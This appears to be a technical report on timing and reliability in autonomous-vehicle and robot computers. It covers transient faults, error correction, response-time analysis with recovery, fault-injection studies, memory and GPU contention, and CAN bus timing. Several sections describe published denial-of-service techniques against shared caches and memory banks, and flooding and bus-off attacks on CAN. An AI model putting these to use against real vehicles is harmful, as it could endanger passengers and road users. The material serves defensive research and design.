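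A low supply voltage makes memory cells easier to disturb and causes the timing errors in logic described earlier. Xie and colleagues simulated these timing errors for an arithmetic circuit that normally runs at 0.9 V. The leading bits of a result failed most often because they tend to depend on the longest carry chains. Many of the errors were therefore large.

In the NVIDIA presentation *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, Saxena (2021) puts the raw rate of transient faults at tens of thousands per billion hours, compared with hundreds for permanent faults. At 50,000 per billion hours, one car would have a fault every 20,000 hours of driving and a fleet with 10,000 cars on the road would have one every two hours, though most of these faults do no harm.

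Aircraft are exposed to many more neutrons than systems on the ground. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) used neutron-beam tests of an embedded chip to estimate failure rates at 40,000 feet above New York. On average, programs on the chip's ordinary processors would run for more than 148 months before failing, while an image classifier that used a neural accelerator built in the chip's programmable logic would fail after four months.

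The effect of a bit flip also depends on how long it lasts. A program soon overwrites a register, but a flipped bit in a stored network weight can affect every camera frame until the weight is reloaded. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) compared the two cases using a learned agent that had to cross a simulated grid. Errors that lasted one step hardly changed the agent's success rate, because it could make up for one bad move. Errors that stayed in memory did far more damage.

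NASA saw a similar difference when it irradiated an AI accelerator. Minor errors disappeared at the next inference, because the chip refreshed its data from a separate memory. In several other cases, the model kept identifying the wrong objects until someone reset the system.

### Which outcomes cost time

A fault can have the following outcomes. Some studies count crashes and hangs as detected errors, while others list them separately.

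| Outcome | What happens | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The flipped bit does not affect the result. | None |
| Corrected | The memory hardware repairs the bit. | Negligible for the repair, but reporting it stopped the cloud server described earlier for 133 ms |
| Silent error | The result is wrong but arrives on schedule. | None at first, though the machine may need extra actions to finish its task |
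| Detected but not correctable | The hardware reports an error that it cannot repair, and the program usually stops. | Restarting the program and repeating the job |
| Crash | The program stops, for example after using an invalid memory address. | The same, and sometimes a reset of the device |
| Hang | The program never finishes. | Waiting until a timer expires, then restarting |

In Saxena's example, a car's cameras deliver 30 frames a second and the car can tolerate the loss of three frames, so a repair has to take less than 100 ms. At 75 mph, the car travels 11 feet in that time.

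A hang can use up this allowance before recovery even starts. The usual defence is a *watchdog*, a timer that triggers a restart if a program stops responding, but it has to wait long enough to avoid restarting a program that is just slow. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of graphics processors (GPUs), classed a program as hung once it had run for more than twice its normal time. Under the same rule, a perception job that normally takes 60 ms would lose 120 ms before the restart began. The lane detector LaneNet averaged 82 ms but once took about 340 ms, so a watchdog set to twice its average would sometimes kill a healthy job.

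Sensors have their own processors and software, which can fail in the same ways. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists lost packets, dropped frames and irregular timing as temporary faults. But if a sensor's driver software crashes, the data stops until the sensor or the process is restarted.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word of data. The common version can correct one flipped bit per word and detect two. When a GPU with this protection detects two flipped bits in a word, it stops the program, so some runs that would have produced a wrong answer produce none.

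In *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2022) compared the rates of silent errors and of crashes and hangs on two generations of NVIDIA GPU, Kepler and the newer Volta. They tested the GPUs in a neutron beam about 100 million times as intense as natural radiation. With error correction off, silent errors were 1.2 times as frequent as crashes and hangs on Kepler and 4.1 times as frequent on Volta. With error correction on, crashes and hangs were instead 2.2 times as frequent as silent errors on Kepler and 2.7 times as frequent on Volta.

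The Volta comparison is confounded because the team ran different programs with error correction on than with it off. Volta's memory also sits on top of the processor, so the beam hit both. The direction of the change is still plausible, because error correction removes many silent errors and adds a new reason for programs to stop.

Saxena reports no silent errors in NVIDIA's own beam tests with full error correction. Those tests represented 2,000 years of natural exposure, compared with more than two million in the study by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, so they were less likely to reveal rare errors.

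Double flips may also become a larger share of errors. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports that multi-bit errors in GPU memory are becoming relatively more common, and calls codes that could correct the failure of a whole memory device expensive and impractical for GPUs.

A program may be able to avoid a crash if it has a clean copy of the damaged data. Network weights do not change during a drive, so the program could reload any that are damaged. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues suggest using the GPU's error reports to trigger the reload. For most of their test programs, they could also identify the cause of most crashes from the logs, so resetting the GPU's driver would be enough. Without that information, their setup might have to turn the whole computer off and on. They counted these events but did not publish how long each kind of reset took, which a car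 designer would need to know.

### Running the calculation twice

Error-correcting memory cannot detect mistakes in arithmetic. Rech (2024) describes memory as easy to protect but says that logic has no efficient protection. Software can check for impossible results, such as infinity, with little computation. But when Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU, only 1% of the corrupted values were of this kind. About half were zeros, which can look like ordinary data. The proportions may differ for transient faults.

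A more thorough check is to run the calculation twice and compare the results. This doubles the amount of computation, and if the copies run one after the other, it also doubles the time. A 60 ms perception job would then take 120 ms and no longer fit into a 100 ms period, unless the designer uses permitted deadline misses to make room for the check. Two processors can run the copies at the same time, but if the results differ, the system can't tell which is right and has to calculate again. With three copies, it can take a majority vote and continue immediately.

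In a *lockstep* processor, two cores execute the same instructions, either together or a few clock cycles apart, while a circuit continuously compares their outputs. This detects an error almost immediately, whereas comparing only finished results detects it at the end of the job. The system must still recover by repeating the work or restarting the cores.

A car can also carry two complete computers, either of which can drive. Saxena argues for this mainly because it allows more time for repair. With one computer, the repair has to finish within 100 ms, but if a second can take over, the repair can wait until the driver next switches the car off. This works when one computer crashes or hangs, but if both run the same detector on the same crowded street, both are likely to be slow.

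### Adding recovery to the response-time equation

Repeating a job takes processor time that other tasks may need. Burns, Davis and Punnekkat (1996), in *Feasibility analysis of fault-tolerant real-time task sets*, warned that this can itself cause missed deadlines, and extended response-time analysis to check for it. Their equation has one new term:

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ + ⌈R/Tₑ⌉ F

As before, C is the task's own execution time and the sum covers interruptions by more urgent tasks. Tₑ is the shortest time between two errors, so ⌈R/Tₑ⌉ is the largest number of errors that can occur during the response. F is the longest recovery the task may have to wait for, either its own or a more urgent task's. If recovery means running the whole job again, F is the longest execution time among these tasks.

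The three tasks in the earlier example had execution times and periods, in ms, of (2,10), (5,20) and (6,25). Suppose that at most one error occurs while the third task is responding. The longest possible recovery is then a second run of its own 6 ms job, and the equation becomes

R = 6 + ⌈R/10⌉ × 2 + ⌈R/20⌉ × 5 + 6

Starting from 6 ms, the successive values are 19, 21, 28 and 28 ms, so the response time with an error is 28 ms. Without an error it was 15 ms. Repeating 6 ms of work therefore adds 13 ms, and the job misses its 25 ms deadline.

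The other 7 ms arise because both more urgent tasks become ready again at 20 ms and interrupt the third job once more, as happened earlier when it needed 12 ms.

Lima and Burns (2003), in *An Optimal Fixed-Priority Assignment Algorithm for Supporting Fault-Tolerant Hard Real-Time Systems*, observed that a job that has just failed has less time left than usual, and proposed giving its recovery a higher priority. If the third task's second run in the example goes before the other two tasks, it starts by 15 ms and finishes by 21 ms. The most urgent task may then wait 6 ms, but it still finishes within 8 ms of becoming ready, ahead of its 10 ms deadline. The second task also meets its deadline, so the same processor can tolerate the error if it runs the work in a different order.

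Lima and Burns tested their method on 18,000 randomly generated sets of ten tasks, measuring how short the interval between errors could get before a task missed a deadline. Changing the recovery priorities shortened this interval by 10% or less on average, but by up to 78% in some cases. They left out sets that used more than 90% of the processor, because these could seldom tolerate even one error.

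The single-error assumption is reasonable for random radiation. If errors arrive independently, once every 20,000 hours on average, the chance that a second follows within 28 ms is about four in ten billion. Burns, Punnekkat and colleagues generalized this reasoning in *Probabilistic Scheduling Guarantees for Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Systems*. They find the highest error rate at which every task still meets its deadlines, then calculate the probability that errors never arrive faster than that during the system's lifetime. Calculations that assume independent errors do not cover bursts, which a low supply voltage or a failing power supply can cause.

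The equation also assumes that the system detects every error and that each error affects only the running task. Lima and Burns explicitly exclude a flipped bit that crashes the operating system. After such a crash, the system needs time to reboot and may also need time to rerun every interrupted job.

### Checkpoints

After an error, a program that saves its state at intervals has to repeat only the work done since the last save, or *checkpoint*. Saving takes time even when no error occurs. Punnekkat, Burns and Davis, in *Analysis of Checkpointing for Real-Time Systems*, extended the schedulability tests to include both the time spent repeating work and the time spent saving.

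Suppose the third task in the example saves its state halfway through, and each save takes 0.5 ms. The task now needs 6.5 ms when nothing goes wrong. After an error it repeats at most 3.5 ms, including the save, but an error in the second task can still add 5 ms. The equation gives a response time of 27.5 ms, so the third task still misses its deadline. If saving took no time, the response time would be 20 ms. The 0.5 ms save pushes the job past the moment when both other tasks become ready again.

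With a checkpoint in the second task, the deadlines hold after one error. The second task then needs 5.5 ms, the longest recovery falls to 3.5 ms, and the third task finishes within 19.5 ms. However, a job of the third task can now take 16 ms instead of 15 even without an error.

More checkpoints reduce the work lost to an error but add time to every job. When programs exchange messages, their checkpoints must also be consistent. Otherwise, one program could return to a point before it sent a message that another has already received. Zhang, Wang and Kong represent the dependencies between such programs as a graph and calculate the number of checkpoints that minimizes the total time along the graph's longest path.

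Checkpoints suit long calculations better than perception. If a fault interrupts the processing of a camera frame, the car may do better to drop that frame and start on the next, which is more recent. A planner or localization program that has built up its state over many frames would lose more work without a checkpoint.

### Slow reads from storage

Vehicles typically keep maps, network weights and logs in flash storage, which holds data as electric charge. The charge leaks over time, especially in worn or hot cells. If the drive's error correction fails at first, the drive rereads the same cells with slightly different voltage thresholds, sometimes several times. The program eventually receives correct data, so the fault appears only as a slow read.

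One slow read rarely matters. Suppose a normal read takes 0.1 ms, but a worn block takes 1 ms because it needs ten attempts. A program that needs a thousand worn blocks in sequence then waits one second instead of 0.1 seconds. If a car fetches the next part of its map only when that part is needed, localization may stall for that long.

Reloading a damaged model can be slow even with a healthy drive. Reading 2 GB of weights at 2 GB per second takes one second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m. A spare copy in main memory would shorten the wait but use another 2 GB of that memory.

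### Fault injection in driving and robot software

Random faults are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers flip bits deliberately and observe how the machine behaves. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in a driving simulator and flipped two bits in the weights of the network that predicts the car's path.

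The researchers chose which bits to flip for their effect rather than at random. They first found the 100 weights with the most influence on the predicted path, then tried flipping individual bits in those weights and kept the ones that pushed the path furthest in a chosen direction, such as towards unwanted acceleration. The simulator activated the flips when the car was close to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of its lane. In 400 runs, the car came dangerously close to the vehicle ahead in 42% and left its lane in 76%, and collisions occurred in 85.5%.

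Flipping two randomly chosen bits had almost no effect. The car left its lane in 1% of runs, the same as with no fault, and followed too closely in 0.5%. The experiment therefore shows how bad a fault can be, but gives no reason to expect that a random double flip will usually cause a crash. The experiment is closer to what an attacker would do. Other researchers have found bit flips that slow a detector instead of misleading it.

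Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory cannot repair two flips in the same word. It can detect them, however, and can correct both flips if they fall in different words. When this protection works, a double flip is therefore likely to end in a stopped program or a repaired bit rather than wrong steering. The experiment measured only the hazards and accidents that wrong outputs caused, and how long they took to happen. A hazard took about 3.6 seconds to develop, so a one-second reload of the weights might finish in time if the system detected the fault promptly.

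In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran the driving software on real embedded computers while a simulator supplied the camera images and traffic. This method, called *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, can reveal scheduling delays that a pure simulation may miss. Their setup can also delay camera frames and flip bits in processor registers. A frame counts as dropped if it arrives later than the perception software can tolerate.

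The effect of dropped frames depended strongly on the manoeuvre. The results below are from the reference tests with separate perception, planning and control software.

| Camera frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% success | 100% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

The cameras delivered ten frames a second, so at a 10% drop rate the software lost one frame a second on average. If the drops were independent, it would have lost two in a row about every 11 seconds and three in a row about every two minutes. A drop rate does not limit consecutive losses as an (m,K) constraint does. The success rates alone do not show whether isolated drops or clusters caused the failures.

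Bit flips did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception, probably because control errors go straight to the steering and brakes. Yuan and Kurdahi report the processor faults separately from the frame drops, so the effect of both together is unknown. They measure mission success, which combines failures from wrong commands, crashes and late commands. They used the platform mainly to train a language model to write new test scenarios, and they say the model's training objective does not yet include timing.

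Xie and colleagues also examined why bit errors made their Minecraft-playing agent take extra steps. A language model plans the agent's subtasks, and a smaller network chooses each action. The planner's success rate collapsed when about two bits in 100 million were wrong, while the action network tolerated about one in 10,000. An action error affects one step, but a bad plan can misdirect the agent for hundreds of steps. The planner can run again only after 600 steps without success. For a robot that takes 20 actions a second, that would be a 30-second delay, even if every calculation finished on time.

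Xie and colleagues protect the planner without recalculating results. A small circuit replaces any result outside the network's normal range with zero. It works the same way whether or not an error occurs, so the schedule does not change. Smaller errors remain, so they also transform the planner's weights in advance to make it less sensitive to them. This spreads out the unusually large internal values that made the planner fragile.

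The action network runs at a lower voltage when the next action matters less. A small additional network takes about 9 µs to predict how much the action matters, while choosing an action takes 942 µs. In simulations, the combined methods cut the energy used for computation by 40.6% on average without reducing task success.

These experiments leave out many of the faults that would cause a delay. Xie and colleagues injected errors only into the results of calculations, and Wan and colleagues explicitly excluded the control logic that schedules the work. In the neutron beam, crashes came mainly from uncorrectable memory errors, invalid addresses and failed attempts to start a calculation. When the object detector YOLOv3 ran on the Kepler GPU without error correction, crashes and hangs were 5.1 times as frequent as silent errors. The Kepler GPU is now old, and experiments that only alter numbers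 inside a network can't show whether newer GPUs are better.

Earlier work on driving systems had a similar gap. Yuan and Kurdahi point out that AVFI in 2018 and Kayotee in 2019 injected faults into perception, planning and control, but in simulated environments. Researchers have since used real embedded computers, on which they can measure hangs and recovery times, though driving studies still mostly report success and accident rates.

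Recovery also depends on finding the right cause. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, points out that a neural network may run slowly because its accelerator is damaged, because another program is sharing its processor, or because the chip has slowed down to cool off. Darvishi's system combines measurements from the sensors, the model and the hardware to estimate the cause, then chooses a response such as resetting the accelerator or switching to another sensor. A reset might repair a damaged accelerator, but it only adds to the delay if the cause is heat or another program.

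## Contention for processors, memory and power

The response-time equation accounts for all higher-priority tasks on the same processor, but not for programs on other cores. Those programs take no processor time from the task being analyzed, but they can slow it down because the cores of a modern chip share caches, main memory and often a graphics processor. An execution time measured while the other cores are idle can therefore be far too low.

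Even a moderate slowdown can make a task miss its deadline. In the earlier example with three tasks, the third responded within 15 ms and had a deadline of 25 ms. If traffic from other cores makes every job take 30% longer, the third task's response time rises to 19.5 ms, which leaves 5.5 ms of slack. If every job takes 40% longer, the other two tasks both interrupt it again, and its response time rises to 33.6 ms, past the deadline.

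### How one core delays another

When a core needs data, it first looks in its private caches, which are small, fast memories. If the data is not there, the request goes to a larger cache that several cores share, and then to main memory. Programs that find most of their data in the private caches hardly slow down when other cores are busy. In *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) observed this with a localization program on a Rockchip board. They also found that programs that compared stereo images or searched an image for stable regions used the shared cache heavily and slowed down noticeably.

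The simplest conflict in a shared cache is over space. One program's data pushes out another's, and the second program has to fetch its data from main memory again.

Cores also compete for a shared cache's internal buffers. The cache can serve new requests while it waits for main memory, but it needs space in one buffer for each missing item and in another for each changed item it has to write back. When either buffer is full, the cache blocks requests from every core, even for data it already holds. A read that normally takes a few clock cycles may then take hundreds.

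Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, slowed a program on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small four-core computer, by blocking the cache that its cores share. The program read data that fitted in the cache, while programs on the other three cores kept writing to arrays too large for it. Giving each core its own part of the cache cut the first program's miss rate from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the program ran about as slowly as before. In simulations, a larger write-back buffer reduced the blocking, and hardware that fetches data in advance made it worse.

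Caches and main memory are also divided into *banks*, which can work in parallel. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Manley and colleagues, 2024) reports severe slowdowns on a Raspberry Pi 4 when programs used the same cache bank, and none when they used different banks.

A bank of main memory stores data in rows and can have only one row open at a time. Switching rows takes about 60 ns. In the worst case, every request needs a different row of the same bank, and the memory delivers one 64-byte block every 60 ns, or about 1.07 GB/s. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, measured 1.04 GB/s on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, about 0.5% of its 204.8 GB/s peak. Newer memory hardly improves the worst case, because its extra speed comes mainly from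 working on more banks at once.

A program's total memory traffic is a poor guide to how much it can delay other programs, because the delay also depends on how its requests are distributed across memory banks. Suppose a critical program sends one request to each of eight banks, and another program also sends eight requests. If the other program spreads its requests evenly across the banks, each critical request waits behind at most one of them. If it sends them all to one bank, the critical request to that bank may wait behind all eight, and the critical program can't finish until that request returns.

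Memory writes cause more interference than reads because the memory controller processes them in batches, and reads from every bank have to wait during each batch. In *SBA*, Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that on an Intel server the resulting backlog spread from the memory controller back towards the cores and delayed even requests for data already in the shared cache.

On many robot computers, the GPU shares main memory with the ordinary cores. It can issue thousands of requests at once, which compete with the few requests from a control task. Zhang and Ma (2026) studied this contention in *Ripple*, using the DGX Spark, a compact NVIDIA computer for running AI models. One of their language models moves about 15.2 GB of data for each token, or word fragment, it produces, while the robot tasks they examined move at most 1.6 GB per job. Sensors use the same memory too. According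 to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), camera and USB transfers arrive in bursts and often have hardware priority, so a neural network can stall even when the average bandwidth looks sufficient.

### How large the slowdowns are

The table lists the largest slowdown in each experiment, except for the DGX Spark, where the range covers different numbers of processor threads.

| Computer | Program that slowed down | What ran beside it | Slowdown | Study |
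|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Synthetic reads from the shared cache | Three programs writing to memory | 346× | Bechtel and Yun, 2019 |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | Depth from stereo images | The same three programs | 81× | Bechtel and Yun, 2019 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | Synthetic reads from one cache bank | Programs using the same cache bank | 8.7× | Sullivan and colleagues, 2024 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Synthetic reads from main memory | Three programs writing to one memory bank | 88× | Sullivan and colleagues, 2026 |
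| AMD server | Language model with 8 billion parameters | Three threads writing to one memory bank | 280× | Mamandipoor and colleagues |
| DGX Spark | Mapping, point search, stereo vision and data retrieval | A language model on the GPU | 1.7–2.5× | Zhang and Ma |

In all but the last row, researchers wrote the interfering program to do as much harm as possible. On the Raspberry Pi 3, the Raspberry Pi 4 and the AMD server, that program needed no special privileges. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Bechtel and Yun, 2020) describes a hypothetical vehicle that reserves some cores for critical tasks and others for apps the owner downloads. A malicious app could delay the critical tasks even if the operating system kept it away from their cores and data. It might also be hard to spot, since the attack on the server used less than 1 GB/s of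 memory bandwidth while stretching a 90-second run of the language model to seven hours.

The results depend heavily on the chip. The write attack that severely slowed the Raspberry Pi 3 had no significant effect on the older Raspberry Pi 2. None of these machines is a production vehicle computer, so the figures can't predict the delay in a particular car.

The DGX Spark result is the most relevant to ordinary operation, because a robot may need the language model for its own planning. The smallest slowdown measured there, 1.7 times, is well above the 1.4 times that broke the schedule in the example. The same tasks did not slow down on a server whose GPU had its own memory.

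### Heat and power limits

A chip lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit. The perception job described at the start of this report waited 15 ms for the GPU and computed for 60 ms. If the clock slows by 30% and the computation slows in proportion, the computation takes 86 ms. The response time is then 101 ms, just over the 100 ms deadline.

If thermal throttling makes one job late, the next will probably be late too, because chips cool slowly compared with a 100 ms period. Throttling can therefore cause a long run of missed deadlines and violate an (m,K) constraint that allows occasional misses. A designer can prevent this by budgeting for execution times measured at the lowest clock speed the chip may select, but this leaves some capacity unused when the chip is cool. Alternatively, the car could switch to a smaller network before the chip overheats.

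Timing results apply only to the power setting at which they were measured. Pradhan and colleagues ran their Orin in its default 30-watt mode. Zhang and Ma name temperature as a cause of variation between runs on the DGX Spark. They could not control it, so they used extra memory traffic to test how their scheduler responded to changing conditions.

### Neural networks without priorities

The running time of a network such as LaneNet varies even with a fixed input, and it can vary more when other networks share the GPU. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues criticized frameworks without priorities, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. In such a framework, an urgent pedestrian detector may have to wait for a low-priority network that has just started.

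Priorities alone do not solve this, because a program cannot recall work it has already submitted to the GPU. On the DGX Spark, a language model takes 69 to 74 ms per token and a vision-language model takes 285 ms per image, while the robot tasks have deadlines of 45 to 70 ms. Zhang and Ma tried pausing both models whenever a critical task was active. Each pause took effect only after the current pass through the model finished, and in one test the worst-affected task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines.

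The number of networks running at once also affects timing. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025), one or two copies of an image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano spent almost no time blocked. With more copies, the processes were delayed because they had to take turns.

Splitting a GPU's cores between two networks stops them from competing for cores, but they still share the GPU's cache, memory and internal connections. *PairSight* (2026) isolates the effect of this sharing by timing each operation on the same number of cores with and without another network running. Operations that mainly move data slowed markedly more than those that mainly calculate. A scheduler that pairs one of each, on the assumption that they need different resources, will underestimate the delay to the operation that moves data.

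### DART's pipeline

DART, a scheduling framework from the same group as *Know the Unknowns*, was designed to bound the response time of neural networks. It measures how long each layer of a network takes on the available processors, then groups the processors into *nodes*, such as a GPU or several CPU cores. It divides each network into stages that run on different nodes, balancing the load across them. Cores within a node can share the work of a layer.

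Suppose a network has two stages of 20 ms each on different nodes. While the second node finishes one camera frame, the first can start on the next. Each frame still takes 40 ms, but a result is ready every 20 ms. A frame from another network may have to wait at either node. DART therefore calculates the longest possible wait at each stage and adds the time for copying data, communicating between nodes and interrupting GPU work. It can refuse a new task if accepting it could cause missed deadlines.

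Zhu and colleagues report that, compared with existing frameworks, DART cut the worst-case response time of real-time tasks by up to 98.5% and raised the throughput of tasks without deadlines by up to 17.9%. The existing frameworks had no priorities, which made them an easy baseline to beat, so these best-case figures mainly show how much time an urgent task can lose when a framework does not prioritize it on the GPU.

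DART is still a useful baseline for later systems if researchers run the same networks and report worst-case response times. Zhang and Ma, for example, reported deadline misses and language-model throughput and did not test against DART, so their results do not show which approach is better. A new comparison should also include heavy memory traffic, because Zhu and colleagues left interference in shared memory to future work.

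### Dividing the cache, memory and GPU

*Cache partitioning* reserves part of a shared cache for each program or core. The operating system can do this by choosing where to place a program's data in memory, or the hardware can reserve fixed slots in the cache. Pradhan and colleagues compared the two methods on two Rockchip boards and found that both usually reduced interference. Since neither was consistently better, the researchers favour the simpler hardware method for most uses.

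Cache partitioning helped less on the Jetson AGX Orin, where only the hardware method was tested. The Orin's cores all share another cache behind the partitioned one. In one test, giving the critical program a quarter or half of the partitioned cache made it slower than with no partitioning. Partitioning can also increase traffic to main memory, because an interfering program with less cache has to fetch more of its data from there. On the Rockchip boards, partitioning gave no protection against long streams of writes, which bypass the cache.

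Running the programs in separate core clusters worked better. The Orin's 12 cores form three clusters, each with its own cache. An interfering program caused far less delay from a different cluster than from the same one.

The operating system can assign separate memory banks to different cores. This prevents conflicts over a bank, but the cores still share a memory controller, and a backlog there can delay requests to other banks.

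*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares three NVIDIA mechanisms for isolating programs that share a GPU. Multi-Process Service lets several programs run at once but does not strictly divide the GPU between them. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both the compute units and the memory, and it isolated programs well on a data-centre GPU. The Jetson Orin computers do not support MIG. They can use Green Contexts, which reserve compute units for a program but leave memory shared. On the small Orin Nano, Green Contexts allow only two partitions of four compute units each.

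Reserving compute units has little effect if memory is the bottleneck. Zhang and Ma cut a language model's allocation from 48 GPU units to eight, the minimum allowed, but the robot tasks on the CPU cores ran only slightly faster.

### Limiting memory traffic

*Bandwidth regulation* limits how much memory traffic a core can generate. MemGuard, a widely used research tool for Linux, counts each core's requests to main memory and stops the core once it uses up its budget for the current interval, typically 1 ms. Bechtel and Yun (2019) added a separate, lower budget for writes, because writes cause most of the harm. With limits of 500 MB/s for reads and 50 MB/s for writes on the attacking cores, the worst slowdown on the Raspberry Pi 3 fell from 345 times to 1.2 times. Most ordinary programs ran at nearly full speed under the same limits.

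An attack on a single memory bank is harder to stop because it needs little traffic. Mamandipoor and colleagues tested the regulators built into two servers. Intel's failed to protect a language model even at its strictest setting. AMD's worked with a cap of 128 or 256 MB/s but failed at 512 MB/s. Since the AMD processor does not show which core is causing the congestion, an operator would have to impose the low cap on harmless programs as well. On the Intel server, the researchers' own regulator checked for full queues instead of high bandwidth and slowed the likely source, and the language model ran only about 8% slower than it did alone.

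Strict regulation can greatly slow the programs it restrains. Sullivan and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier study of cache banks in which keeping a protected task within 1.1 times its normal duration made the throttled tasks up to 300 times slower. One reason is that a 1 ms interval is long enough for a harmful burst of requests.

A 2026 study of main memory proposes a separate bandwidth limit for each memory bank. In a simulated four-core chip, an overall limit of 53 MB/s for three cores kept the slowdown of a critical task on the fourth to 10% during an attack on a single bank. Limiting each of the eight banks to 53 MB/s protected the task equally well against that attack and let the three cores use up to 424 MB/s if their requests were spread across the banks. Ordinary programs ran 5.74 times as fast on average as they did under the overall limit. The regulator would enlarge the chip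 by less than 0.5% and lower its maximum clock speed by 3%, but it has to be built into the hardware, so a software update can't add it to existing robots.

### Admitting GPU work by deadline

Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, needs no new hardware. It divides a model's work into groups of layers whose memory traffic is known in advance. From the completion times of past jobs, it estimates how much each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays each critical task on the ordinary cores. It can then convert a job's slack into a traffic allowance:

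allowance = (deadline − expected time without GPU traffic) / delay per gigabyte

If a job has a deadline of 60 ms, normally takes 40 ms and is delayed 4 ms by each gigabyte of GPU traffic, its allowance is 5 GB. Ripple releases the allowance gradually as the job runs. When GPU work starts, Ripple subtracts that work's traffic from the allowance of every running critical job. It admits more GPU work only if the added traffic fits within the smallest remaining allowance.

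Zhang and Ma compared Ripple with other methods on four combinations of robot tasks and models. Only Ripple consistently kept every robot task's miss rate below 2% and met every deadline of the vision-language model. In one combination, the language model with Ripple achieved 90.4% of the throughput it had under the pausing method, which had missed 84.8% of deadlines. When Zhang and Ma added two bursts of memory traffic from other cores, one task missed 0.6% of its deadlines during the first burst and 1.0% during the second. Without continuous updates to the estimates, it missed 60.4% and 67.0%.

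A task that runs ten times a second has 1,000 jobs in 100 seconds, so a 2% limit lets it miss 20 deadlines. If those misses were consecutive, the robot would go two seconds without a new map of nearby obstacles. Ripple would need an additional rule to satisfy an (m,K) constraint, which limits the misses in any K consecutive jobs.

### What isolation costs

Full isolation would let engineers measure each program alone and rely on the result whatever else the computer runs, and it would also protect against hostile programs that nobody anticipated during testing. However, other programs cannot use the reserved capacity even when it is idle. A designer who plans for the worst case on the Orin can rely on only about 1 GB/s of memory bandwidth, or 0.5% of the total. Reserving one of its three clusters for critical tasks leaves other programs with two-thirds of the cores. A GPU with its own memory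 does not compete with the ordinary cores for main memory, but it usually needs more power.

The effect of strict isolation on other programs also depends on the task. A small steering controller may fit in its core's private caches, so isolating it takes little from them. A large perception network needs so much memory bandwidth that reserving enough for its worst case could leave almost nothing for other programs. It makes more sense to isolate the controller strictly and manage the network with budgets, as long as the car can tolerate an occasional late result from the network.

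Aviation guidance allows both approaches. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published AMC 20-193 on multicore processors in 2022, and the US Federal Aviation Administration followed with AC 20-193 in 2024. Developers who follow either document have to identify how programs on different cores could interfere with each other, verify that their countermeasures work, and show that the programs' combined demands do not exceed the capacity of the shared resources.

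If the platform robustly separates programs in both time and resources, developers may determine each program's worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, they have to run all the software in its final configuration and test any programs that could still interfere with each other. A car maker that tested this way would have to repeat much of the work after replacing a perception network, since the new network's memory traffic could slow unchanged programs.

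## Delay, loss and false time on networks

A result that leaves one processor on time may still reach the next one late or not at all, because messages queue for shared wires inside a vehicle and radio links between machines lose some of them. A message with a wrong timestamp can do harm even if it arrives promptly.

### Waiting for the wires

Control units in a car mainly exchange messages over Controller Area Network (CAN), a two-wire bus that Bosch released in 1986. Only one message can get through at a time. Each message begins with an identifier, and if two units start together, both send their identifiers bit by bit while reading the wires. A 0 overrides a 1, so a unit that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and tries again later. The message with the lower identifier therefore goes first, but it cannot interrupt a message already being sent.

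Response-time analysis works for messages as well as tasks. At 500 kbit/s, a message with the full 8 bytes of data occupies the bus for up to 0.27 ms. Suppose a braking command competes with ten more urgent messages, each sent every 10 ms. The command may have to wait for all ten, and for one less urgent message that has already started. Including its own transmission, it arrives within 12 × 0.27 ms, or about 3.2 ms. Each time noise corrupts a message, the sender transmits it again, which adds about 0.3 ms.

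An attacker who floods the bus sends urgent messages back to back. In the response-time equation, this adds a task whose execution time equals its period, so the calculated response time grows without limit. Less urgent messages wait for as long as the flood lasts, and the delay can become permanent loss if the receiver stops waiting. *The Vehicle May Be Sick* (2026) describes a flood that delays a diagnostic session until a timeout aborts it.

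A minimum interval between messages restores the bound. *CAN Disabler* (2026) presents a bus controller that checks outgoing messages against a whitelist and enforces such an interval. If it allowed a compromised unit one urgent message every 2 ms, the braking command in the example would still arrive within about 3.8 ms. The check took at most 6.25 µs.

Attackers can also use CAN's error handling to silence a single unit. A unit adds 8 to a counter whenever one of its transmissions fails, and it disconnects from the bus (a state called *bus-off*) once the counter passes 255. Starting from zero, this takes 32 failures in a row, which last about 10 ms at most at 500 kbit/s if no other messages intervene.

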